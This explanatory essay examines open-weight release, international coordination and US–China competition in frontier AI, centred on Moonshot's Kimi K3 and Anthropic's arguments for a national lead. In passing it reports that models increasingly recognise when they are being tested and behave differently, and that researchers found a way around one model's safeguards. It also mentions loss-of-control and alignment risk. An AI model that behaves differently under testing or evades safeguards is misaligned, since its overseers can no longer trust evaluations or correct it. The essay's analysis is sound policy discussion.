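# Collaboration, national competition and openness in frontier AI development

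## What openness, collaboration and competition mean in frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose AI models. Frontier developers are the companies that train models at or near that level: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and, slightly behind them, Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and DeepSeek. These companies and their governments expect large commercial and military advantages from having the best models, but they disagree about how to pursue those advantages. Some want developers to publish their models so that others can build on them, some want one country to stay ahead of its rivals, and some want the rivals to agree on common limits, though many people want two of these at once.

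### Weights, compute and degrees of openness

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the model performs well, and anyone who has the finished file can run the model. Training and running a model both require compute, or processing power, which comes mostly from advanced chips in data centres. More compute has tended to produce more capable models, so governments have used it as a rough marker of the frontier. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations used in training. According to Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, the order barely addressed open models, except to group those above the threshold with the other models that needed testing before release.

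With a closed model, the weights stay on computers that the developer controls, and customers use the model through an app or a paid programming interface (an API). The developer can watch for misuse, fix faults for everyone at once and cut off a customer. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them on their own machines and alter them, so the developer gives up most of that control. In GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026), the law professor Chinmayi Sharma attributes the public risk to users having their own copy, because they can alter the model in private and keep running an old version after the developer has found a serious flaw in it.

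An open-source model, in the strict sense, comes with its training data and training code as well as its weights, so outsiders can study how the developer made it and could in principle recreate it. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, publishes models of this kind. Most models that politicians and journalists call "open source" are only open-weight.

Kimi K3, the Moonshot model behind much of the present argument, is a good example of how broadly the word "open" can be applied. Its 2.8 trillion weights fill 1.56 terabytes, and Moonshot recommends running them on 64 or more specialised chips, so very few of the people who could download the model could use it at home. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, noted that the licence also requires companies selling access to hosted models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial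 use if they and their affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months. On the day the weights came out, seven providers were already offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Most customers, then, would still rent an open-weight model of this size, but they could choose between sellers. The Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) uses the looser term "open-source" in its title, as did Moonshot's launch press release. Willison observed that the company keeps to "open weight" in the material around the licence.

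### Publishing weights, disclosing risks and coordinating with rivals

Publishing a model's weights, disclosing its risks and coordinating with rivals are separate decisions, though arguments about "openness" often treat them as one. Disclosing risks, through test results or incident reports for example, is called transparency, and a company can practise it without releasing any weights. Coordination means that rivals agree on tests, share warnings or slow down together, so no developer can settle it alone. Companies and governments combine the three in almost every way.

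Moonshot AI published the weights of its K3 model but disclosed less about its risks. Its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), lists more than thirty benchmark results and some of the model's faults, including a tendency to make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf. None of the benchmarks tested dangerous abilities such as hacking or help with biological weapons. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans on Chinese open source* (Feng, 2026) reports that the company also did not disclose which chips it had trained on. The article appeared in the South China Morning Post, which is owned by Alibaba, one of Moonshot's backers. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested K3's hacking skills and found them significantly below those of other frontier models.

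People who adopt open weights are not necessarily choosing transparency either. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models (2026)* counted the models that appear in AI research papers. In papers relying on a single model family, Chinese models made up 60.5% of open-weight use, and Alibaba's Qwen alone made up about half. The paper interprets the growth of open weights in research as a move towards particular Chinese models, and cautions against taking it for a broad movement towards open science.

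Anthropic is nearly the opposite of Moonshot. It sells closed models, and it has proposed legal disclosure duties for developers like itself. According to The Decoder, these developers would have to publish a safety framework, a "system card" for each high-risk model, and a risk report at least every six months, and notify a government agency of serious security incidents within 15 days. Anthropic wants both competition and coordination with China. In an essay on the state of the contest in 2028, it urged the United States and its allies to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, and supported safety talks with Chinese experts, which it expects such a lead to help. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in a July 2026 statement, published as Anthropic (2026). He asked for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and added that testing would have to be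 global to be effective, "which means even the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] would need to be on board". Amodei also wants tighter limits on chip sales to China, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, although he denies that protecting the business is the aim.

The Trump administration promoted open-weight models as part of its strategy for national competition in AI. The US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), whose full title begins "Winning the Race", argued that open models free startups from dependence on a closed provider, let businesses and agencies keep control of sensitive data, and let academics run experiments that require access to the weights. It also argued that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become worldwide standards in some areas of business and in research, and that America therefore needed leading open models "founded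 on American values". The plan left each developer to decide whether to release its models openly, but said the government should create a supportive environment, chiefly by making compute easier for startups and academics to obtain and by encouraging smaller businesses to adopt open models. It also called for countering Chinese influence in international bodies and for stricter enforcement of export controls, including location checks on the advanced chips needed to train rival models.

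China's government has framed its AI policy as cooperation. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) describes AI as an international public good and proposes cross-border open-source communities, shared technical documentation and fewer "technology barriers". It also asks countries to share information about safety risks and to treat the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI. Collaboration in the plan therefore means both joint engineering and joint rules. The plan does not mention model weights, and it limits the open flow of technology to "non-sensitive" resources, which allows Beijing to withhold technology it considers sensitive. Beijing also stands to gain from the plan, since American export controls are a technology barrier and wide use of Chinese models abroad brings influence. Daniels and Dohmen (2026), in *Open Models, Soft Power,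 and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, treat open models as an instrument of soft power for both countries.

### From open publication to Kimi K3

American companies were once the more open ones. Clément Delangue, writing in VentureBeat in 2025, called the United States the global leader in open-source AI between 2016 and 2020, when Google, OpenAI and university groups released the methods that later models use. Delangue has a stake in the argument because he runs Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, but the change at OpenAI is easy to trace. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to share its research. In February 2019 it withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it that November. In June 2020 it offered GPT-3 only through an API.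 When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it also withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, instead released the weights of Llama 2 on 18 July 2023 for research and commercial use, though companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed its permission. According to Delangue, developers later made tens of thousands of variants of the Llama models.

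The balance between countries shifted on 20 January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model that works through a problem in written steps before answering. Within days R1 became the most-liked model in Hugging Face's history, and within a week American share prices fell. Delangue said Americans were building AI on Chinese foundations for the first time.

The United States released its action plan on 23 July 2025, and China released its own on 26 July. Daniels and Dohmen point out that the US plan marked a shift from proprietary models towards open ones. OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss, in August 2025, but kept its best models closed. China renewed its offer a year later. The Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) describes a plan of 17 July 2026 that encourages countries to build international open-source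 communities together.

Moonshot had unveiled Kimi K3 the day before. The company conceded that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol, then the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, in overall performance, but claimed that it consistently beat the other models tested. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that developers in blind comparisons preferred K3's front-end code (which produces the part of a website that users see) to that of every leading American model, but warned that early benchmarks may overstate how reliable a model is in ordinary work. Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, put the price at $15 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), against $50 for Fable. Demand soon exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity, and the company stopped taking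 new subscribers within days, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Such shortages are one practical reason to publish a model's weights, since other companies can then serve the customers the developer cannot. Moonshot released K3's weights on 27 July.

### Why Kimi K3 became a matter of national policy

Companies had released model weights before, but now a Chinese company was giving away a more capable model, and Washington had become warier of models that capable. Gordon reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027. The US government had begun to treat the strongest American models as security risks. It had temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards, and it had at first told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to selected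 partners. The Chinese company, which was outside American law, was about to permanently release a model close to those in general ability, though not in hacking.

No American agency could stop Moonshot from releasing K3's weights, and nobody could recall them afterwards. Washington could still restrict chips, sanction the company, or impose rules on American businesses that wanted to use the model. Officials had already drafted several measures of the last kind. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, which would have effectively cut off American access without a licence. The White House also considered making companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches. Colleagues who feared stifling innovation blocked those plans, but K3 revived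 them. Since American companies were turning to Chinese models to save money, a ban would also have sent customers to OpenAI and Anthropic. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused "the leading closed labs" of wanting that. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban.

The two governments quarrelled more directly over the origins of K3. *White House* (Stan, 2026), a news report for The Next Web, carried an American official's claim that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips and trained K3 on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation. Nvidia's chief executive, whose company wants to sell chips in China, disagreed. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, defended open models and ordinary distillation but condemned covert copying on an industrial scale, and that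 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. China's commerce ministry flatly rejected the charge in a statement that CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* (2026) describes as Beijing's first direct response.

American industry was also divided. In Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, a large group of companies that included OpenAI and Google, but not Anthropic, opposed restrictions on open weights. *Pacing the Frontier* followed four days later, with signatures from 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, according to Willison (2026). Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. China's commitment to open release had also begun to look conditional. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) pointed to reports that China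 was considering export restrictions on its own open-weight models, and argued that a government so committed to control would not long tolerate the free release of models with dangerous abilities and easily removed safeguards.

Most people in the dispute argue from one of four positions, or from a mixture of them:

- Nobody can govern AI well unless companies and countries collaborate and developers work in the open.
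- The United States and its allies should keep a lead over China in the most capable models, because an authoritarian state with the strongest AI could gain lasting military power and deepen repression at home.
- A country competes best by releasing open weights, because the models that everyone builds on spread its influence abroad and keep its own market competitive.
- Building AI at scale and putting it to use across an economy matters more than being the first to reach a new capability.

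## The case that AI cannot be governed without collaboration and openness

A government can write rules for the companies on its own territory, but the models its citizens use, and the harm those models do, often come from somewhere else. Advocates of collaboration and openness build their main argument on this mismatch. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Serious harms from AI cross borders.
2. Each government can inspect only its own developers.
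3. Nobody will trust a rule that nobody can check, or obey it for long.
4. Effective rules therefore need developers to disclose what they know and governments to act together.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research behind most of these steps. Governments set up the project after the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England, and more than 30 countries and international bodies nominated its advisers. The report's list of these countries includes China but not the United States. The report recommends no particular policy, so it provides evidence for the argument without endorsing it.

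António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told a summit in India in February 2026 that "AI does not stop at borders" (The Statesman, *UN chief Guterres calls for Science-led global AI governance*, 2026). Products in healthcare, finance and education rely on a few models, mostly American and Chinese, so a fault in one model can appear in many countries at once. Firms can also move to wherever the rules are loosest. At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, the prime minister, Mia Mottley, said when asked that an AI company should pay if one of its agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) hacked a Barbadian bank (UN news report carried by allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). But Barbados would have to collect the money from a company in another country.

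Developers publish only part of what they know about a model's training data, the safety problems that came up during development and the results of internal tests. A regulator can demand the rest from a developer in its own country, but few countries have one. Of the notable models developed in 2024, 64.5% came from the United States and 24.2% from China. A government can still test a foreign model that it can rent or download, and British and American officials have tested Kimi K3. But from outside, it cannot see how the company trained the model or gain access to the more capable systems that, according to Bengio and colleagues, leading companies keep for internal use.

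The claim about trust arises because caution can put companies and countries at a disadvantage. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival, and a government may hesitate to slow its own companies if it thinks other governments are not doing the same. Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026) reported that Guterres warned in September 2026 of "a race to the bottom on AI safety". Inspections would let each side see that the others were keeping their word, but they are hard to carry out. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) points out that inspectors can physically examine an aircraft or a uranium enrichment plant, whereas companies train frontier models inside data centres that outsiders can barely see into. This difficulty is a reason for collaboration but also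 a problem for the argument, because if nobody can check compliance with a national rule on training, an international rule would face the same problem until someone works out how to check it.

International coordination also has drawbacks, which Bengio and colleagues list. It limits sovereignty, leaves countries less room to try different rules, and can mean long negotiations between governments that want different things. Countries have little reason to accept these drawbacks for harms that stay within one country. The case for coordination is strongest for risks that one careless developer could impose on everybody, such as a model that helps a novice make a biological weapon.

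### Decisions that companies make for the public

A second argument is about who decides how much risk is acceptable, and it would apply even if every AI company were in the same country. At present, the developer usually makes this judgement before each release. Bengio and colleagues found no established way to validate these judgements before release, and found that companies often set their risk tolerance implicitly, through internal policies and practices. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models, but most such efforts are voluntary. If test results also stay secret, voters and legislators can't tell whether they would have accepted the same risk.

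Guterres sees this as a transfer of power. In Barbados he said that power once shifted among countries and now moves "from States, from governing institutions to a small number of companies and persons". He had already complained in a July 2026 speech in Geneva, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety*, that most countries had no say in decisions that would shape their futures. By his count, 111 of the countries at that meeting had never taken part in any discussion on AI.

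OpenAI says it agrees. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote that the company did not want to see power "concentrated among a few companies, governments, or individuals". Sam Altman is OpenAI's chief executive and Jakub Pachocki its chief scientist, and their own company benefits from the concentration of power they were writing about.

### What the advocates ask for

On 23 November 2026, weeks before he was due to leave office, Guterres called on governments to begin talks on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", which he wanted within a year. According to *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), a report from China's state news agency, Xinhua, the framework would cover shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight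 of advanced models, and support for countries to implement them. He also asked for more transparency about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council the next day that companies had to be accountable too. "Power on this scale cannot go unaccountable," he said, and he compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, whose makers had to earn public trust.

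Nothing on that list requires a developer to publish weights. Guterres does favour open models, but as a way to build capacity in developing countries. In *Technology that will shape the future of humanity*, a speech in Shanghai in July, Guterres (2026) called China's open-source strategy "an enormous global success" while discussing what those countries need to use AI at all: models they can adapt, affordable compute and training. He discussed common approaches to testing and responsibility separately, under safety.

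The 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs makes the same division. Its article on innovation covers open-source communities, while a separate article on safety proposes a system for testing and evaluating risks, different levels of control for different kinds of AI, and ways of tracing misuse. The safety article also suggests platforms through which countries would recognise one another's safety assessments. That would help a government with no frontier developer of its own, which could rely on an assessment made elsewhere if it trusted the assessors.

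President Xi Jinping also treated openness and control as separate aims. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (Xi, 2026), delivered at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, he first urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" to boost innovation. He then said AI must be secure and controllable, and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep it under human control. He wanted countries to agree on a global framework by consensus, with an important role for the United Nations. He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept", a complaint that fits American chip controls well.

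Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks some observers misread Xi's line about open source as a decision in favour of open weights. The phrase "open source and openness" goes back to a 2017 Chinese plan, before modern language models existed, and Chinese rules on generative AI commit the state to equal emphasis on development and security. Beijing could stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, so Webster infers that officials did not regard K3 as an unacceptable risk. He concludes that they have not yet decided how to balance open models against control. Xi ended his speech by asking for measures to "forestall loss of control". The speech therefore gives little support to the idea that openness makes AI governable.

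OpenAI has asked for an international body with more power over developers. Altman and Pachocki wrote that commercial and national competition create incentives that are "hard to escape", and that an international organisation should help to coordinate the leading AI efforts, partly so that the world could slow frontier development when safety work needed time to keep pace. In May 2026 OpenAI had backed a US-led body with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). In July Altman proposed, in the Financial Times, a US-led forum that would make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". That offer works only with closed models, since nobody can withhold a model that anyone can download. It would also suit OpenAI, which makes its money by selling access to closed models.

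### Which governance tasks need published weights

Even if governance needs transparency, it may not need open weights. That depends on what the people doing the governing are trying to do.

| Governance task | What outsiders need | Must the weights be public? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing how a model responds to users | Access through an API | No |
| Testing what it can do without its safeguards | The weights or similarly deep access, for approved testers | No |
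| Reporting incidents | Records from the developer and from users | No |
| Auditing a developer | Internal documents, test results, training data | No |
| Reproducing research | A fixed copy of the model, sometimes its data and code | Often |
| Examining a foreign model in depth without its developer's consent | The weights | Yes |

Testers can question a model through an API and record its answers, which is enough for many benchmarks. Red teams, groups that attack a model to find its weaknesses, often need more, and Bengio and colleagues report that they tend to miss faults when their access is limited. A developer can give them deeper access privately, by opening the model fully to auditors before release or by releasing it in stages to larger and larger groups. It can then fix what private testers find before anyone has a copy. Even with deeper access, testers may miss faults, because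 models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and behave differently.

Publishing weights can make incident reports worse, because the developer cannot see how people use their copies. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which keep their best models closed, have signed a European Union code of practice that commits them to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office.

Audits cover the company as well as the model. An auditor may want to know who approved a release or what the developer's own tests found, and the weights don't contain that information. Access to the weights is also no substitute for access to the training data. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering that data kept models from learning dangerous biology, so an auditor has good reason to ask what a developer left in. A closed developer that cooperates may be easier to audit than one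 that publishes its weights but answers no questions.

Research is a better argument for open weights. A scientist who wants to check a colleague's result needs the same model, and a company can change or withdraw a model that it offers only through an API. Anyone with the weights can keep a fixed copy, study its internal workings and retrain it. More people can also look for flaws, although they may not find them. Few could repeat the original training, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model.

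Published weights also help governments that have no power over the developer. Most countries cannot order Moonshot or OpenAI to admit inspectors, but they can examine K3 closely if they can pay for the chips. This partly solves the problem of inspecting foreign developers without requiring a treaty, but it covers only the models that companies choose to release, and only after their release. The UN's scientific panel on AI has encouraged countries to test models in their own languages, because models can be less safe in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. A country can find such faults through an API, but to fix them it needs either the weights or a developer that sells retraining as a service.

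Open weights do more about the concentration of power than about inspection, since they make users less dependent on the developer. But releasing them is also a decision that one company makes for everyone else. The public had no more say over the release of K3 than it has over a closed model, and less chance of a correction later. Mottley wanted Barbados to have a "kill switch" that would cut off a company's models in an emergency, and no government can do that to copies in private hands abroad. (Whether attackers or defenders gain more from those copies is a separate dispute.)

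### AI as a global public good

Beijing describes AI as an international public good. *Has the AI race shifted* (Shao and Graylin, 2026) proposes that the United States and China both treat civilian AI as a global public good while keeping their national security programmes. Grace Shao runs a China-focused newsletter on the AI industry, and Alvin Wang Graylin is a fellow at Stanford University and the Asia Society. They hope this would calm an arms race on which they estimate American technology companies will spend about a trillion dollars a year.

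Economists define a public good as something one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to stop anyone from using, such as street lighting. Published weights come close, because copying a file costs very little, but the compute needed to run them does not, because two users cannot both have the whole of a chip at once. Participants at the Barbados summit therefore asked for shared regional pools of chips, and Guterres has proposed a global fund to pay for skills, data and computing power.

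Knowledge about safety fits the definition better than the models do. A good test for a dangerous ability, or a report of a near miss, is useful to every government and easy to pass on. Governments could share nearly all of this knowledge while developers kept every model closed. The exceptions are details such as a working attack, which are best kept among people who can fix the fault.

Shao and Graylin argue that the risk of criminals misusing open models strengthens the case for the two countries to collaborate and embrace open source. That shared danger is a good reason to agree on tests and warnings, but it is not a reason to release more weights, and may be a reason to release fewer.

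### Whom the call for openness serves

American officials suspect that China wants common rules because it is behind. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that Washington could discuss AI with Beijing because "we are in the lead", and that this lead was also why China was interested in guardrails. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, quotes and disputes his remarks.

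Open weights invite a similar suspicion, since a company that cannot sell the best model loses less by giving away a good one. Some of the evidence comes from people who like open models. Shao and Graylin say that Chinese companies turned to open release because they lacked chips, not as part of a grand strategy. Webster adds that open releases attract investors and talent, may bring customers to Chinese cloud services, and challenge the high prices of American companies. Such motives also exist outside China. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), the French developer Mistral AI presents open weights as a way for France to gain sovereignty in AI. Zheng (2026), in *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence*, describes "open source" and "inclusive AI" as part of Beijing's argument for its own vision of global governance.

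Supporters of collaboration can reply that the side in front has interests too. Bessent also said that the United States would put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into the rules and then "roll those out to the world". Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times (2026) in July, accused Washington of wanting global rules that would lock other countries into permanent disadvantage. Small states also stand to gain cheaper access to AI and a voice in the rules. If having an interest disqualified a speaker, almost nobody could take part. Motives are a reason to doubt promises, but they don't affect whether a model built in one country can do harm in another.

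A more useful test of those who call for disclosure is whether they would accept it themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed rules that would bind themselves, though large companies can also bear the cost of compliance more easily than small competitors. Beijing's proposal for mutual recognition of safety assessments would be a good test of its willingness to disclose, because foreign governments have little reason to recognise an assessment unless they can see how the assessors reached it.

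## The case for keeping a national lead

Shared tests and incident reports would do little about a model that a government trained in secret for its own army. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in a statement the company published on 27 July 2026 that such a model could be the most dangerous of all. The statement summarizes the case that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian states, above all China, in AI.

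### Amodei's two fears and three measures

Amodei's main concern is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has. It could then gain permanent military superiority, or repress its own people far more deeply than it can now. He considers the Chinese Communist Party the most capable threat, though not the only one. His concern applies regardless of whether the models have open weights or American businesses use them. The worst case may be a model that only the Chinese army and the Ministry of State Security use, for drones and surveillance.

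Amodei's secondary concern is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. Open weights matter more to this concern than to his main one, and he thinks open-weight models may carry a higher risk than closed models, whichever country they come from.

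Neither fear leads Amodei to support a ban on open-weight models. Stopping American companies from using Chinese models would not keep AI from the Chinese army, and it would probably not affect terrorists, who are unlikely to operate as legitimate American businesses. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. However, in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed letting the government block individual models that present unacceptable risks. Outside testers would check every model above a compute threshold for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that would speed up the other three. The rule would probably restrict open-weight models more, because testers would have to assume that users can remove the safeguards.

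Amodei's July statement proposes three measures instead of a ban. He wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. His argument relies on scaling laws, the pattern that more compute produces more capable models. China makes few advanced chips, so he concludes that it cannot overtake the United States without American ones.

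He also wants the government to deter distillation on an industrial scale. Copying a model's abilities from its outputs takes much less compute than training from scratch, so it lets Chinese companies partly get round the chip limits. Amodei does not think it can carry them past the American frontier, but he thinks it can bring them within a few months of it. (How well either measure works in practice is a separate dispute.)

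The remaining measure is mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. Weaker models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. Testing addresses the fear of misuse, while the chip limits and the action against distillation mainly address the fear of a stronger China. The chip limits would also help Anthropic commercially, and so would action against distillation, which would protect the company's models from copying. Testing would impose costs on Anthropic too. It is also the only one of the three measures that needs China's agreement, so Amodei is asking China to cooperate while trying to deny it chips. He thinks limited cooperation is possible because China also has reason to fear biological weapons made with AI.

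### How a gap of months could become decisive

A six-month lead in technology rarely decides anything between large countries, so proponents of keeping a national lead have to explain why AI would be different. In the June essay, Amodei starts by imagining a state with "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" of 100 million inhabitants, of whom 10 million each work on military strategy, making drones, weapons research and intelligence. A nation without such AI, or even one three years behind, might be like medieval swordsmen facing US Marines from the Second World War.

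A three-year lead is much longer than anyone expects, and longer than the 12 to 24 months Anthropic wants. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, could extend the shorter lead to three years. Amodei notes that models already write most of the code at major AI companies.

The gap could grow if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose two countries' models improve at the same pace, but one country is six months ahead. Once its models are good enough to take over most AI research, its progress speeds up sixfold. The other country reaches the same point six months later. By then the leader has made 36 months' worth of progress at the old pace, so its six-month lead has become a three-year one. A 12-month lead would grow to three years with only a threefold speed-up. Once the rival speeds up too, the gap stops growing but does not close.

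Some researchers expect even larger speed-ups. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's estimate that a century's worth of technological progress in a decade "seems likely" if nobody agrees to slow down. But the example works only if the leader has enough chips to run its automated researchers and the rival cannot copy the results in the meantime. This helps explain why Amodei cares so much about chips and distillation.

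The case for keeping a national lead also depends on faster research producing better weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could speed up all future military innovation. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplied training data to AI companies.) A state with what the paper calls "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its enemies without overcoming their nuclear weapons, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed their critical infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also defeat the nuclear weapons, by finding every hidden submarine and mobile launcher or by shooting down any missiles fired in retaliation.

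In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) oppose a race to superintelligence, but they explain what a decisive military advantage for the winner would require. The winner's military power would have to grow very fast, because other states could catch up or interfere if it grew slowly. It would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence, because the United States could not impose its will on a country that could still destroy American cities.

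They also give an example of how a government that cares only about survival could choose to build superintelligence despite the danger. The government believes that it has a 10% chance of losing control of the system if it builds one, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if it holds back. It considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of its own, whether China loses control or gains the upper hand. On those numbers, building is the safer choice. This is the strongest form of the argument for a lead, because a government can accept it while believing superintelligence is dangerous, as long as it thinks leaving it to a rival is worse.

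Amodei argues that AI could strengthen repression because it could infer the most private details of every citizen's life from widely available information, and because an army of drones would obey unlawful orders that human soldiers might refuse. A regime with such tools might never fall. But a government could use them on its own people without being ahead of the United States, and a model a year behind the frontier may be good enough. An American lead by itself would therefore do little to protect Chinese citizens. Chip limits might do more, to the extent that they restrict how much AI the Chinese state can run.

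### Winning as American policy

The US government also wants to stay ahead, though for a wider range of reasons. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris on 11 February 2025 that the United States was the leader in AI and that the administration planned "to keep it that way". According to Roll Call's transcript of the speech, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he promised that America would build the most powerful systems at home with American chips. Vance also promised to block adversaries from acquiring dangerous AI capabilities, and warned other countries that technology partnerships with authoritarian regimes never benefit them in the long term.

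Amodei quotes Vance's remark that authoritarian regimes have stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armies and surveillance. The two men disagree on regulation. Amodei, who runs one of the largest AI companies, is asking for safety rules. Vance said that the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", and advised governments to be suspicious when "a massive incumbent" asked for safety rules.

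The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which also promotes open models, opens by declaring that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" and compares the contest to the space race. It argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. This argument is about market share as much as military power, and it does not depend on recursive self-improvement. The plan therefore combines export promotion with export controls. American companies are to export complete packages of chips, models and applications to allies so that those countries do not turn to rivals. Washington is to extend export controls to more components of chipmaking machines, and to threaten tariffs against allies that sell China products American companies are barred from selling there.

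Amodei thinks the wish to "diffuse our technology stack around the world" underrates AI. In the June essay he describes it as a habit left over from the internet and telecommunications, and compares AI to nuclear weapons. He proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries. Members would defend one another and reject AI-powered repression. Other countries could join if they met the coalition's standards, and ideally the whole world would eventually join.

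The administration also has a more modest reason for wanting a lead. According to the plan, dangerous abilities in American models are likely to preview what foreign adversaries will soon have. A government that tests its own companies' models would therefore have some warning of threats from abroad. Even a lead of a few months would be useful for this purpose, which doesn't require dominance.

Such distinctions are rare in public rhetoric. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta competes with Chinese developers, on the importance of measures that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AI that performs most cognitive tasks as well as the most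 competent people).

### What the leader would be ahead in

Critics object that "lead" has no agreed meaning. Bauschard (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI and education, asks in *The Race to What?* which abilities the lead is in, how large it is and how long it will last. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while China has AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. Bauschard suggests judging a lead by whether it changes what one side can do to the other.

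Amodei offers Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding security flaws, as proof that AI models now have strategic consequences for nations. Graylin, who has spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, replies in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that this advantage was highly temporary. Graylin points to tests that soon showed OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, to be as good at hacking, and to reports that unauthorised people had gained access to Mythos.

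Graylin's example shows that one company's lead can vanish quickly, but OpenAI is also American, so the example doesn't show that a national lead can. In July 2026 the United States had the kind of lead that Bauschard's test would count, because Kimi K3 was well behind other frontier models at hacking, even though the gap in general ability was small. It would be clearer to speak of leads in particular abilities than of one national lead, and some of those leads may be worth much more effort to protect than others.

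Graylin also objects more broadly that the race has no finish line. Artificial general intelligence, however people define it, would keep changing, and competitors would reproduce it. America's nuclear monopoly lasted four years. This is a fair criticism of talk about "winning", but the case for a lead requires only a period in which one side could do something irreversible. In the example of the sixfold speed-up, six months might be long enough.

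### From better models to military domination

Bauschard mainly complains that Amodei asserts the danger of Chinese domination more than he demonstrates it. To turn a better model into a drone army, a country still has to find the minerals, build the factories, train the engineers and get the equipment to the battlefield. The AI geniuses Amodei envisions could help with much of this, but they would still have to wait for mines and factories to be built.

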